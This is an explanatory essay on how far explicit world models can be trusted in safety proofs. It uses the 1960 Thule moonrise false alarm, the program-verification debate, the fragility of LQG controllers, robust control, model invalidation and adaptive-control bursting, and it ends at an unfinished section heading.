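# Explicit World Models and the Problem of Validating Them

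## The argument and its terms, through a false missile alarm in 1960

An explicit world model describes how an environment responds to actions, in a form that people or programs can inspect, such as equations, rules or code. Engineers use these models to prove that a machine will behave safely before anyone switches it on. The proof gives a conditional guarantee, meaning that the system is safe if the model is right. Critics reply that someone must still check the model, which may be no easier than checking that the machine is safe. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Most AI systems show learned behaviour, which comes from training rather than from rules or a model that someone has written down. The current proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI would have developers use an explicit model to prove that their systems are safe.

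The criticism is older than modern AI. Brian Cantwell Smith, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, stated it clearly in a 1985 paper for a physicians' symposium on accidental nuclear war. He began with a radar station at Thule, in Greenland.

Thule, the first site of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, began operating in September 1960. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) report in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that its radars could detect intercontinental missiles some 3,000 miles away and give close to 15 minutes' warning, with a rough count of the warheads and an estimate of when and where they would land. On 5 October, radar echoes from the rising moon set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time, at the headquarters of the North American air defence command, NORAD.

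According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by the Air Force's Air Defense Command (ADC), the moon crossed the lower of the radar's two fan-shaped beams first and the upper one 20 minutes later, which is slow for a missile whose whole flight should last about half an hour. In ADC's account, the staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9 percent and notes that some sources describe a "sense of panic". Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, credits an informal conference at which people reasoned that the system was new, that tensions were not especially high and that Khrushchev was in New York. The mood in the room is uncertain, since the Air Force had reason to prefer the calm version, but nobody disputes that the moon caused the alarm.

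The designers had not thought of the moon. DDRE's *BMD Assessment* (1961), by the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reports that only a few years earlier engineers had thought it remarkable to receive any radar echo from the moon, whereas by 1961 such echoes were numerous and powerful. The designers had probably kept an assumption that was reasonable for weaker transmitters. Engineers soon found a way to keep lunar echoes out of the computer. They went on improving the model of what could appear in the sky over Greenland as other unexpected signals arose. ADC records that false alarms came next from vehicles near the radar reflectors and from signal generators that crews used to maintain the receivers. Satellites and their fragments then required another modification in July 1961.

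Smith asked whether a proof would have helped. Program verification, a branch of computer science, aims to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces it to proofs about small programs by Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann. By 1985 the technique could handle programs of a few hundred lines, by Smith's estimate, while the missile defence system then under discussion would need at least ten million. Smith's main objection, however, was that the moon would still have set off the Thule software even if someone had proved it correct.

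His argument distinguishes between the program, the model and the world. Programmers first form a model of the problem and then write the program in its terms. Traffic light designers, for example, assume that every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road and can cross within a set time. But bicycles contain too little iron, and Smith once saw a tractor stranded halfway across when the cross-light turned green. A correctness proof establishes that anything that obeys the program also satisfies a formal description of proper behaviour. Since programmers write both the program and the description in the terms of the model, the proof covers the link between program and model but not the link between model and world. At Thule the program worked as the model required, but the model did not include the moon, and neither would a formal description written in the same terms.

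A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, given a model of its environment. Validation means gathering evidence that the model is accurate enough for its intended use. A misspecification is a difference between the model and the world that matters for the conclusion people draw from the model, as the missing moon did. Every model leaves things out, and many omissions are not misspecifications. For example, a model of how patients absorb a drug can safely ignore their taste in music.

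Misspecification differs from another fault that Smith describes, in which the specification doesn't capture what its writer wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C, and proves that the program does this. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. The programmer left part of the requirement unstated but made no mistake about arithmetic. Real contracts run into both faults together. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. The buyer also assumes it won't fling projectiles when the door opens, and the supplier assumes nobody will put a running toaster inside.

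He also concluded that testing a system in a simulator cannot validate its model, because the simulation runs on that model. If a program survives a million simulated attacks, that is strong evidence that it fits the model, but no evidence that real attacks, or real moonrises, look like the simulated ones.

### The relocation argument

Smith did not lay out his case as a formal argument, and later critics of explicit models have used it in several versions. In full it goes roughly like this:

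1. A proof of safety needs a mathematical description of the environment to reason about.
2. The proof therefore establishes that the system is safe if that description is right.
3. Nothing in the proof is evidence that the description is right.
4. Accidents happen in the world, so the system keeps whatever risk comes from errors in the description.
5. People can find those errors only by observation, testing and judgement, and this is as hard as checking the system's behaviour by the same means.
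6. So the explicit model has moved the reliability problem to the validation of the model without reducing it.

Steps 1 to 4 are close to truisms. Step 5 is a claim about how much work two different jobs take, and the earlier steps do not support it. Writers who use the relocation argument often defend the truisms and then assert the conclusion without defending it. They might mean any of three things by the argument.

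They might mean only that every guarantee from a model is conditional on assumptions. Logic alone nearly settles this, since refuting it would take a proof about a physical system that assumes nothing about the physical world. Experience can show how much the assumptions matter in practice. They deserve most of the attention if investigators of failures in proved systems keep finding that the trouble began in an assumption, and less if the investigators mostly find worn parts and careless maintenance.

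They might mean that what remains to validate is as hard to check as what the proof removed. To test that claim, one would have to compare, for the same system or similar ones, how many observations and how much time and expertise it took to validate the model with what it would have taken to test the behaviour directly, and which errors each method missed. There are reasons to expect the answer to vary. People can use a good model of gravity for thousands of machines, and can test it piece by piece. Smith, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, allowed that some areas are "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relations are regular and well defined. He included warehouse inventories and the flight paths of arriving aircraft, and contrasted them with negotiations in a conflict. He also granted that trying to write a proof forces people to state their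 model completely and often reveals errors in it, which reduces the validation problem instead of moving it. For missile defence, validating the model was hard, but nobody could test the real behaviour at all short of a war.

The harshest meaning is that a proof makes matters worse by giving people unwarranted confidence in the model. Testing this false-confidence reading requires evidence of what people do after they receive a proof, such as whether they cancel trials, reduce safety margins or remove the operator. According to Smith, people doubted the Thule alarm partly because the system was new. A certificate of correctness might have weakened that doubt, but this is conjecture. Smith's own advice was milder, which was to treat a proof as "at best added insurance" on top of experience in use.

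### Putting numbers on a wrong model

How much a doubtful model matters depends on how strong a claim someone rests on it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for catastrophic risks, with the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as their test case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. An expert's calculation yields P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. What everyone wants is P(X), and the laws of probability connect the two:

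P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Take a system with a proved risk of one in a billion, 10⁻⁹. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the model behind the proof is wrong, and one chance in a hundred of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻² × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵

The true risk is about ten thousand times the proved one, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Cutting the proved risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would therefore reduce the total by only about one part in ten thousand. Halving either the chance that the model is wrong or the chance that a wrong model leads to disaster would roughly halve the total. In the Thule alarm, the model was certainly wrong, but it didn't lead to disaster because people stood between the alarm and the missiles, and they noticed that the system had predicted an attack without predicting any targets. A runtime monitor automates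 this sort of check by testing during operation whether observations still agree with the model.

A calculated risk can be far lower than is credible, because the argument behind it may be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had assessed the risks of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a rule of thumb: someone who is 99 percent sure an argument is sound can use it to lower a risk estimate by a factor of a hundred at most, whatever number the argument contains.

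Where could a figure for P(not A) come from? Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three conditions: the background theory is adequate (T), the model derived from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). They treat the last as independent of the others, so that

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

A computer-checked proof bears on C, the calculation factor. If each factor stood at 0.999, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.003, and perfect calculation would reduce it to about 0.002. That is a real gain, and it is sometimes larger because calculation errors are common. The same paper gives dose errors in hospitals at about 1 to 2 percent and, from a sample of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, flaws in roughly 11 percent of statistical results. For whole arguments, it uses the retraction rate of biomedical papers, which one statistical model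 estimates would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. How well these rates for prescriptions and journal articles apply to a world model that a team has reviewed for years is unknown, but the example's one in a thousand does not look pessimistic.

Ord and colleagues chose the word "adequate" because a model need only predict the relevant features of the system at the required precision, even if it is not correct. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that yields only global temperatures may be adequate for one decision but not for another that depends on local rainfall. The model of the sky at Thule might have been adequate for a weaker radar. Validation is therefore always relative to a context of use, the particular question and conditions for which a model is to be trusted.

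One objection to the calculation is that doubt about an argument might be as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. That is fair for middling probabilities, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can hardly go any lower. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the doubt can never go away. It can shrink, however. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. Independence is hard to achieve, though, and two teams that both forget the moon have not produced independent arguments.

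The formula also shows what would have to be true for the equal-difficulty and false-confidence readings to hold. Suppose the risk without a proof is one in a hundred, the same as when the model is wrong. The proof has then cut the risk from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, a thousandfold, so it is still well worth having even though the proved figure of 10⁻⁹ is badly misleading. On these numbers the conditional reading is true, but the claim that the problem has merely moved is false. Suppose instead that one model in ten is wrong, and that operators who trust the proof remove so many safeguards that a wrong model leads to disaster half the time. The risk is then about 0.05, five times that of the unproved system. For a proof to do net harm, wrong models have to be fairly common and people have to lower their guard because of the proof, and one can look for both conditions.

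### Fetzer, his critics and the exact cases

The sharpest public quarrel over this began three years after Smith's paper, when the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification* (1988) in the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientists' professional society. Fetzer argued that the idea of program verification confuses two senses of "program". In the first sense, a program is an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove things about. In the second, it runs on a machine and is part of a causal process. He wrote that reliable verification of programs in this second sense "is not even a theoretical possibility".

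Fetzer worried about the gap between the abstract program and the physical machine that executes it, whereas Smith's gap lies between the model and the environment. The American warning system has had failures of both kinds. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts one of the kind that worried Fetzer. In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip put the digit 2 in place of zeros in routine messages, so NORAD's computer reported first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The hardware had stopped behaving as described, but the model of the environment was not at fault.

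Ten verification researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), accusing Fetzer of attacking a "straw man". They said that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about programs on physical hardware, and that many technical papers carefully stated the limits. They added that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied in the same pages that two founders of the field, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had made the absolute claim in their work. He denied having called verification useless, but said nobody should pursue it "in the false belief that it can" guarantee performance.

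The textual evidence for his target is weaker than it first looked. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He quoted a famous sentence of Hoare's saying that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment" after "executing it", which make the claim conditional. Barwise answered, reasonably, that "environment" may mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and that Hoare may never have decided which. On the whole, the ten researchers described their literature correctly, and in doing so they conceded the conditional reading. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, was still arguing for that reading three decades later. In a column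 that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost word for word Smith's complaint from 1985.

Barwise also separated the correctness of a program, which concerns whether the machine carries out the intended algorithm, from the correctness of a computer system, which concerns whether it does the intended job in the world. He thought the models needed for the first were good, because people built the computer and know how it works. The second requires a model of the surroundings and of the users, including their beliefs and their clumsiness. He judged modelling the computer, or even the solar system, "a piece of cake" by comparison. If he is right, the difficulty of validation depends heavily on what the model describes, so we can't expect a single verdict on the equal-difficulty reading. One can now test his optimism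 about programs against the record of software with computer-checked proofs.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, replied to Smith in *Limiting Program Verification*. Smith held that every abstraction distorts its subject to some degree. Ladkin answered that leaving something out need not distort what remains. The statement that a jacket is red is exactly true even if it omits the jacket's pockets. If there are five oranges in a bowl, arithmetic about the number five applies to them exactly. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel, by contrast, is a separate object that resembles the aircraft only in some respects. Ladkin wrote that Smith's argument applies to models of that kind, and that not every system needs one.

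People can therefore prove some requirements outright. If a program's job is to compute the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, mathematics determines the right answer, and there is no environment to describe incorrectly. To account for faults in the machine, Ladkin proposed rewriting the specification as "either the hardware has failed or the condition holds", which a proof can then establish. The proof guarantees the condition only if the hardware works. Looking back on the Fetzer affair in *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) gave an even shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible in every case. If the specification is a logical truth, any program satisfies it, and the proof takes a single inference. But such a specification rules nothing out, so meeting it cannot make anyone safer.

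Smith had written that there is no theory of how models relate to the world. Ladkin borrowed Bishop Berkeley's reply to John Locke. If we had access to the world only through our models, we could never tell a good model from a bad one, or a model of an aircraft from a model of a turnip. We can sometimes tell, so we must be able to compare a model with the thing itself. This argument shows that validation is possible in principle, but not how much work it takes.

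Ladkin conceded the most important point, that proving a program correct does not in general ensure that it does what people intend, and he named requirements as the weak point in the logic. He also accepted that for two of Smith's own examples, the machine that dispenses drugs to a patient and the missile-warning system, nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. Most systems that people would want to prove safe act on patients, aircraft or traffic, and they resemble the drug dispenser far more than a program that computes the greatest common divisor.

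## An optimal controller that a one percent error makes unstable

Control engineers have worked for decades with explicit models of aircraft and other machines. Many of these models are short enough that engineers can calculate how large an error would break the guarantee of stability. In one famous example, an error of about one percent is enough.

Feedback control means measuring what a physical system (the "plant") is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and acting on the difference, as a thermostat does with a room. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) gives uncertainty about the model as a principal reason for using feedback. But a correction that is too strong or too late can push the plant past its target, which then calls for a larger correction the other way. If the errors keep growing, the feedback loop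 is unstable.

The gain of a component is the number by which it multiplies its input. A loop's gain margin is the factor by which the plant's true gain can differ from the modelled gain before the loop becomes unstable. The gain of an aircraft's control surfaces, for instance, changes during a flight because they become more or less effective with speed and altitude. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a wave travelling round the loop can pick up beyond what the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable.

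The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard recipe for designing a controller. The designer describes the plant by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and assumes that x changes according to the linear equation ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u is the control action. The designer then chooses weights Q and R and looks for the controller that minimizes

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The first term penalizes deviations and the second penalizes effort. The best controller is u = −Kx, where K is a matrix that a computer can calculate from A, B, Q and R.

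LQR controllers tolerate surprisingly large errors, even though the design method doesn't require them to. For a plant with one input, let g(jω) be the complex number describing how much the loop amplifies and delays a wave of frequency ω. If g equals −1 at some frequency, the wave comes back unchanged and sustains itself, which is the edge of instability. Rudolf Kalman showed that every such regulator satisfies |1 + g(jω)| ≥ 1, so g is always at least 1 away from −1. The nearest it can cross the negative axis is therefore at −2. The plant's gain would have to fall by half, or 6 decibels, to bring that crossing to −1, and any increase in gain moves it further away. The phase margin is at least 60 degrees, because a point at distance 1 from zero and at least 1 from −1 must be at least 60 degrees round the circle from −1.

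These guarantees hold only under certain conditions. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that with several inputs, the margins can vanish if R penalizes combinations of inputs. According to Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, the margins also vanish in some cases when the controller acts at intervals, as digital controllers do. The controller must also know the whole state, but most machines have sensors for only part of it.

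The usual remedy for missing sensors is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. It runs a model of the plant alongside the real plant, with the same commands, and adjusts the estimate whenever the measurements differ from the model's predictions. An LQR controller that acts on this estimate is called an LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) controller, where "Gaussian" refers to the assumed distribution of the noise. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

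### From a simulated submarine to "There are none"

Some of the first engineers who tried LQG on realistic problems were disappointed. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, a short history of the field, recount a classified study from the 1970s in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulated, moderately rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues, probably describing the same project, write that the loop became unstable when one of the two actuators saturated, meaning that it could give no more force. A linear model has no such limit. The simulator exposed the fault without endangering a real submarine because it ran on a more detailed, nonlinear model than the one used for the design. It could reveal what the simpler model had left out, though Brian Cantwell Smith was right that a simulator cannot reveal what its own model leaves out.

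The same history provides some evidence for the false-confidence reading. Stability margins had been central to classical design methods. From about 1959, theorists developed methods that guaranteed a stable and even optimal controller if the model was accurate enough. By 1975, Safonov and Fan write, textbooks had reduced the phase margin to little more than an aid to calculation, and most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods. The field had neglected a check after it had acquired a proof. But the neglect ended soon after the design studies went wrong, and Safonov helped to end it, so he is not a neutral source on how bad it was.

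In 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, settled whether LQG controllers had any margins that held in every case. The whole abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." The proof is a single example with two states:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller receives only y, a noisy reading of x₁. The disturbance w has intensity σ and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The true input gain is m, and in the model it is 1. The controller is designed to minimize q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², added up over time.

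The optimal controller has a simple form. It applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between y and x̂₁. The two gains are

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Plant and filter together have four states, and the loop is stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, which gives the conditions

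1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

If q = σ = 60, then f and d are both 10, df is 100, and the conditions become m < 1.01 and m > 0.92. A plant that responds two percent more strongly than its model therefore makes the optimal loop unstable. Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient, and the lower limit under the full test is nearer 0.93.

If the controller could measure both states, the same f = 10 would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.2. In the LQG design, even as q and σ approach zero, f and d fall only to 4, and the upper limit on m rises only to 1.0625. When q and σ are both a million, an error in m of about one part in a million can make the loop unstable.

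A trial run might not have caught the problem. If the test plant had m = 1, the loop would work as designed, and a longer test would reveal nothing about a plant with m = 1.02. Even at m = 1.02, a short trial could miss the instability, because a disturbance would double only about every 16 units of time and could pass for noise. But a few lines of algebra on the explicit model show how little error in the gain the design can tolerate, even though the model's own value for the gain was wrong.

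### How a controller can be optimal and fragile

The fragility comes from the product df. Suppose the plant responds one percent more strongly than the filter's model predicts. The filter treats the extra motion as a disturbance and corrects its estimates with gain d, and the controller then acts on those estimates with gain f. The error m − 1 is therefore multiplied by df, which is 100. At one percent, the resulting term cancels the 1 that kept the first condition above zero.

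The optimization does not penalize this fragility, because the expected cost is an average over disturbances and noise in a model where m is exactly 1. Tolerance of other values of m does not lower that average, so the optimal controller lacks it whenever giving it up reduces the expected cost even slightly. The reduction is real as long as the model is right. A plain PID controller reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. With a standard tuning rule, it can stabilize Doyle's plant for every m above about one third, though its expected cost, which LQG minimizes, is higher.

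Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that LQG does keep the LQR margins if the filter uses the correct model of the altered plant. But the margins are there to protect against errors in the model, so a designer who could meet that condition would hardly need them. They also complain that models rarely come with the range of inputs for which they hold, because "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory".

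Doyle suggested designing the filter as if the plant had extra, fictitious noise, which makes the filter rely less on its model. For his plant, this can recover nearly all of the LQR margins if the fictitious noise enters through the control input. Lee and colleagues point out that the fix somewhat reduces performance on the original objective. They also call their own version of Doyle's example contrived, with no immediate physical application. Controllers descended from LQG are common in industry, and a designer who picks moderate weights and checks the margins may never encounter the problem. Doyle concluded only that designers had to test the margins of each design.

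### Proving stability for a set of plants

Robust control, the field that grew out of these failures, replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, a range of possible models, all of which the design must handle. A common way to write the set is

P(1 + WΔ)

P is the nominal model, Δ is any stable system that doesn't amplify waves of any frequency, and |W| bounds the model's relative error at each frequency. If |W| is 0.1 at some frequency, the plant's response there may differ from the model's by up to 10 percent. |W| usually grows with frequency, since models tend to describe slow motions better than fast vibrations.

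To prove stability for every plant in the set at once, engineers use the small-gain condition. Split the loop into the uncertain part and everything else, each stable by itself. If the uncertain part multiplies waves by at most a, and the rest of the loop by at most b, the whole loop is stable whenever ab < 1, because any wave comes back smaller than it left. For the set above and a controller C that stabilizes the nominal model, this becomes

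|W(jω)T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω, where T = PC/(1 + PC)

In Doyle's loop, with f = d = 10, the part outside the gain error amplifies a constant signal a hundredfold, so the small-gain condition guarantees stability only for errors in m below one percent. This matches the true upper limit of 1.01. It is too strict for decreases in m, where the loop stays stable down to 0.93, because the condition depends only on the error's size and not on its sign.

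Designing for a larger set reduces performance. T is the share of a command that reaches the plant's output, and 1 − T is the share of an output disturbance that remains after control. If the response may be off by 200 percent at some frequency, then |W| = 2 and the condition requires |T| to be below 0.5, so more than half of any disturbance at that frequency remains. At |W| = 4, more than three quarters remains. If the designer assumes errors this large at every frequency, the controller can do very little, and if the plant is unstable without control, there may be no controller that meets the condition.

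The kinds of error in the set matter as much as their size. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026), a set of notes from a graduate seminar at Berkeley, describes a two-channel loop that tolerates an error of 2 if the same error affects both channels alike, but only 0.004 if errors can also connect one channel to the other. Numbers like these can arise when one channel feeds the other with a gain of 250 and nothing flows back. An error that adds a return path with a gain of 0.004 then closes a loop with a total gain of 1. Engineers can use Doyle's structured singular value, written μ, to find the smallest destabilizing error with a given structure. They still have to decide which structures are plausible, and in Recht's example that decision changes the proved margin five hundredfold.

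### Refuting a set with data

The theory, as presented in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on robust stability, assumes that the real plant is in the set. Experiments have to supply the support for that assumption. *Model Invalidation*, a conference paper by the control engineer Roy Smith and Doyle (1989), asks whether any model in a given set, with noise inside a given bound, could have produced exactly the recorded inputs and outputs. If none could, the data have refuted the set. If one could, the set has not been refuted, though a later experiment may still refute it. The journal version, *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992), reduces the question to an optimization that finds the smallest error and noise able to explain the data. It calls "validation" a misleading term, since it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". In 1994, Kameshwar Poolla and co-authors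 worked out a version for data recorded step by step in time.

Suppose an engineer assumes that a machine multiplies its input by some m between 0.99 and 1.01, with measurement noise of at most 0.05. The true m is 1.02, and the noise happens to be zero. An input of 1 gives an output of 1.02, which is consistent with the set, for example with m = 1 and a noise of 0.02. An input of 10 gives 10.2, which refutes the set because it allows at most 10.15. The engineer must now widen the set. Either doubling the noise bound to 0.1 or raising the upper limit on m to 1.02 would account for the reading.

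The choice between the two repairs matters in a linear loop because an error in m can destabilize the loop, while extra noise only makes the output rougher. Smith and Doyle write that no theory exists for choosing the bounds systematically, and that the question is poorly posed because one record can often fit either explanation. In practice, engineers run many experiments to tell the two explanations apart. Here an input of 20 would be enough, since the output of 20.4 exceeds the 20.3 that the noisier set allows.

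It also matters whether the experiment resembles the intended use. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* borrows three plants from a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray:

P₁ = 100/(s + 1), P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), P₃ = 100/(s − 1)

Here s is the frequency variable of control theory. With a constant input and no controller, P₁ and P₂ give almost the same curve, with P₂ trailing by about a twentieth of a unit of time, while the output of P₃ grows without limit. With the simplest feedback, in which the input is the target minus the output, P₁ and P₃ both settle quickly, close to the target, while P₂ oscillates more and more widely. Someone who compared the plants without a controller would have accepted P₂ as a substitute for P₁ and rejected P₃, although only P₃ was adequate for this context of use. Recht's *Small World Models* (2026) doubts that such cases are common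 in small robots, but reports that every robotics student he has asked found modelling the robot well worth the time.

A refutation test can also keep running after the machine goes into service. Smith and Doyle propose using it to detect faults. A slow rise in the error needed to explain the latest data means the machine is wearing out, and a jump means something has broken. The test then serves as a runtime monitor with a precise meaning, but its alarm may come too late to help.

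Robust control shrinks the validation problem, but moves part of it to the choice of set. The bounds come from judgement, no experiment can confirm them, and a saturating actuator may fall outside a set that contains only linear plants. But the claim to be supported is much weaker. "The gain is exactly 1" is almost certainly false for any physical machine, while "the gain is between 0.8 and 1.2" may well be true, and a few good measurements could expose it if it were not. How accurate the model has to be also depends on the controller. For Doyle's LQG loop, engineers must know the gain to within about one percent and keep it there as parts age, whereas the PID controller for the same plant requires only that the gain be above a third of its modelled value. The equal-difficulty reading therefore fails here, at least for errors whose form engineers can describe in advance, although the controller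 that is easier to validate performs less well.

Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" and argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. He is right that nobody should fly an aircraft on a stability proof alone. But the people who run those programmes can use margins to decide what to vary. Doyle's loop could have passed years of trials if it had been tested only at its nominal gain.

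### Learning the controller from data

One might hope to avoid the whole difficulty by learning a controller from recordings of the plant, without writing down a model. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on this. They consider any algorithm that turns N recorded runs into a stabilizing linear controller, and compare its cost with that of the best controller for the true plant. For one unknown parameter, once N is large enough, the worst-case expected excess over plants close to the one in question is at least

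H / (4FN)

H measures how sharply the cost rises when a controller is based on a slightly wrong value of the parameter. F measures how much information each run provides about the parameter. The bound holds whether or not the algorithm builds a model.

In their version of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is again the input gain. They use σ for both the sensor noise and the penalty on effort, and find that as σ shrinks, H grows like σ^(−3/2) while F approaches a constant. Reducing σ a hundredfold therefore multiplies the data needed for the same excess cost by a thousand, even though the cost of controlling a known plant barely changes. A better sensor and a smaller penalty on effort make learning harder because they lead to a more aggressive controller.

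With enough data, fitting an explicit model and computing the optimal controller for it comes within a factor of two of the bound. So for these plants, a learner that avoids explicit models gains almost nothing in the long run. It faces the same sensitivity, but has no equation in which anyone could see it. The theorem is about average cost for linear plants, though. It doesn't cover a learner that has very little data or one that keeps learning while it acts.

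The result also shows a risk of using explicit models. If physics fixes some of the parameters in advance, the learner has fewer to estimate and needs less data. But the designer may fix one of them wrongly, by an amount ε. Lee and colleagues work through a case in which the learner then estimates the remaining parameter correctly, but the excess cost stays at about ε²H however much data it collects. In a fragile design H is enormous, so even a small fixed error can be ruinous.

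H and F depend partly on the machine's design. In another example, Lee and colleagues vary the design of a sensor. One setting makes the plant easier to control and less sensitive to the unknown parameter, but engineers then learn less about that parameter from each run. The best setting therefore depends on how much data they can collect. With little data, they do better to choose a plant that is harder to control but easier to learn.

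## Controllers and agents that learn their model while acting

In adaptive control, a controller keeps learning its model during operation. Engineers have worked on this since the 1950s, and much of the early demand came from aviation, because an aircraft's gain changes in flight. The relocation argument might seem not to apply to such a controller. Its designers would not have to validate the model in advance, because the controller would correct the model whenever its predictions differed from the plant's behavior.

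A typical adaptive controller has two parts, an identifier and a design rule. The identifier compares the plant's output with the model's prediction and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The design rule then calculates a new controller from the latest model, as if that model were exactly right. Other designs adjust the controller directly instead of fitting a model. One of the first, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each parameter in the direction that would reduce the tracking error. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), engineers soon found that the rule could make a loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement. Over the next two decades, theorists developed rules with proofs of stability.

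### Bursting

The proofs did not end the surprises. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews several adaptive methods whose faults were not immediately apparent and usually came to light as unexpected instabilities. One of these is bursting, in which a loop runs quietly for a long time, suddenly goes wild, and then calms down again. A plant with two unknown numbers is enough to produce it:

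ẏ + cy = bu

Here y might be the speed of a motor and u the voltage across it. If u stays constant, y settles at (b/c)u. A long record of steady running therefore determines the ratio b/c very precisely but not b or c separately, because any pair of estimates with the right ratio fits the data.

Suppose that b and c are both 1, and that the designer wants y to approach a target r at a speed of 2, meaning that deviations should shrink like e^(−2t). From the estimates b̂ and ĉ, the design rule calculates

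u = [2r − (2 − ĉ)y] / b̂

If both estimates are correct, this gives u = 2r − y, and the loop does what the designer wanted. If both have drifted to −0.5, it gives u = 5y − 4r. When y is exactly at the target, this controller applies u = r, just as the correct one does, and the model correctly predicts that y will stay where it is. So the model fits every steady observation. But in the real plant, the controller produces

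ẏ = 4(y − r)

The loop has a pole at +4, which means that any deviation grows like e^(4t), or about 55-fold in each unit of time.

More generally, if both estimates equal p, the real loop follows ẏ = −(2/p)(y − r), which is stable when p is positive and unstable when p is negative. Steady data cannot distinguish the two cases, so noise can make the estimates drift uncorrected along the line b̂ = ĉ. Once the loop becomes unstable, y moves enough to give the identifier informative data. The identifier then corrects the estimates, the loop settles, and the drift can begin again.

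A runtime monitor would give no warning before the burst, because the model's predictions are right until then. A small experiment would reveal the error earlier. If y and r are both 1 and someone raises u from 1 to 1.1, the model with both estimates at −0.5 predicts that y will begin to fall at a rate of 0.05, but the real plant's output begins to rise at a rate of 0.1. Such probing also disturbs the output that the controller is supposed to hold steady. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 and called it dual control. A controller for an uncertain plant has to probe the plant to learn about it, but also has to act cautiously to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov call the right mix of probing and caution the "grand goal" of the field.

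If the designer knows that more voltage makes the motor turn faster, an easier repair is to forbid negative values of b̂, which rules out the unstable estimates in this example. This is an advantage of an explicit model, because the constrained parameter has a physical meaning. However, the constraint still allows small positive estimates. With both estimates at 0.05, the controller multiplies y by 39, and such strong feedback is safe only if the plant is as simple as the equation.

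### Stability proofs that left out the fast dynamics

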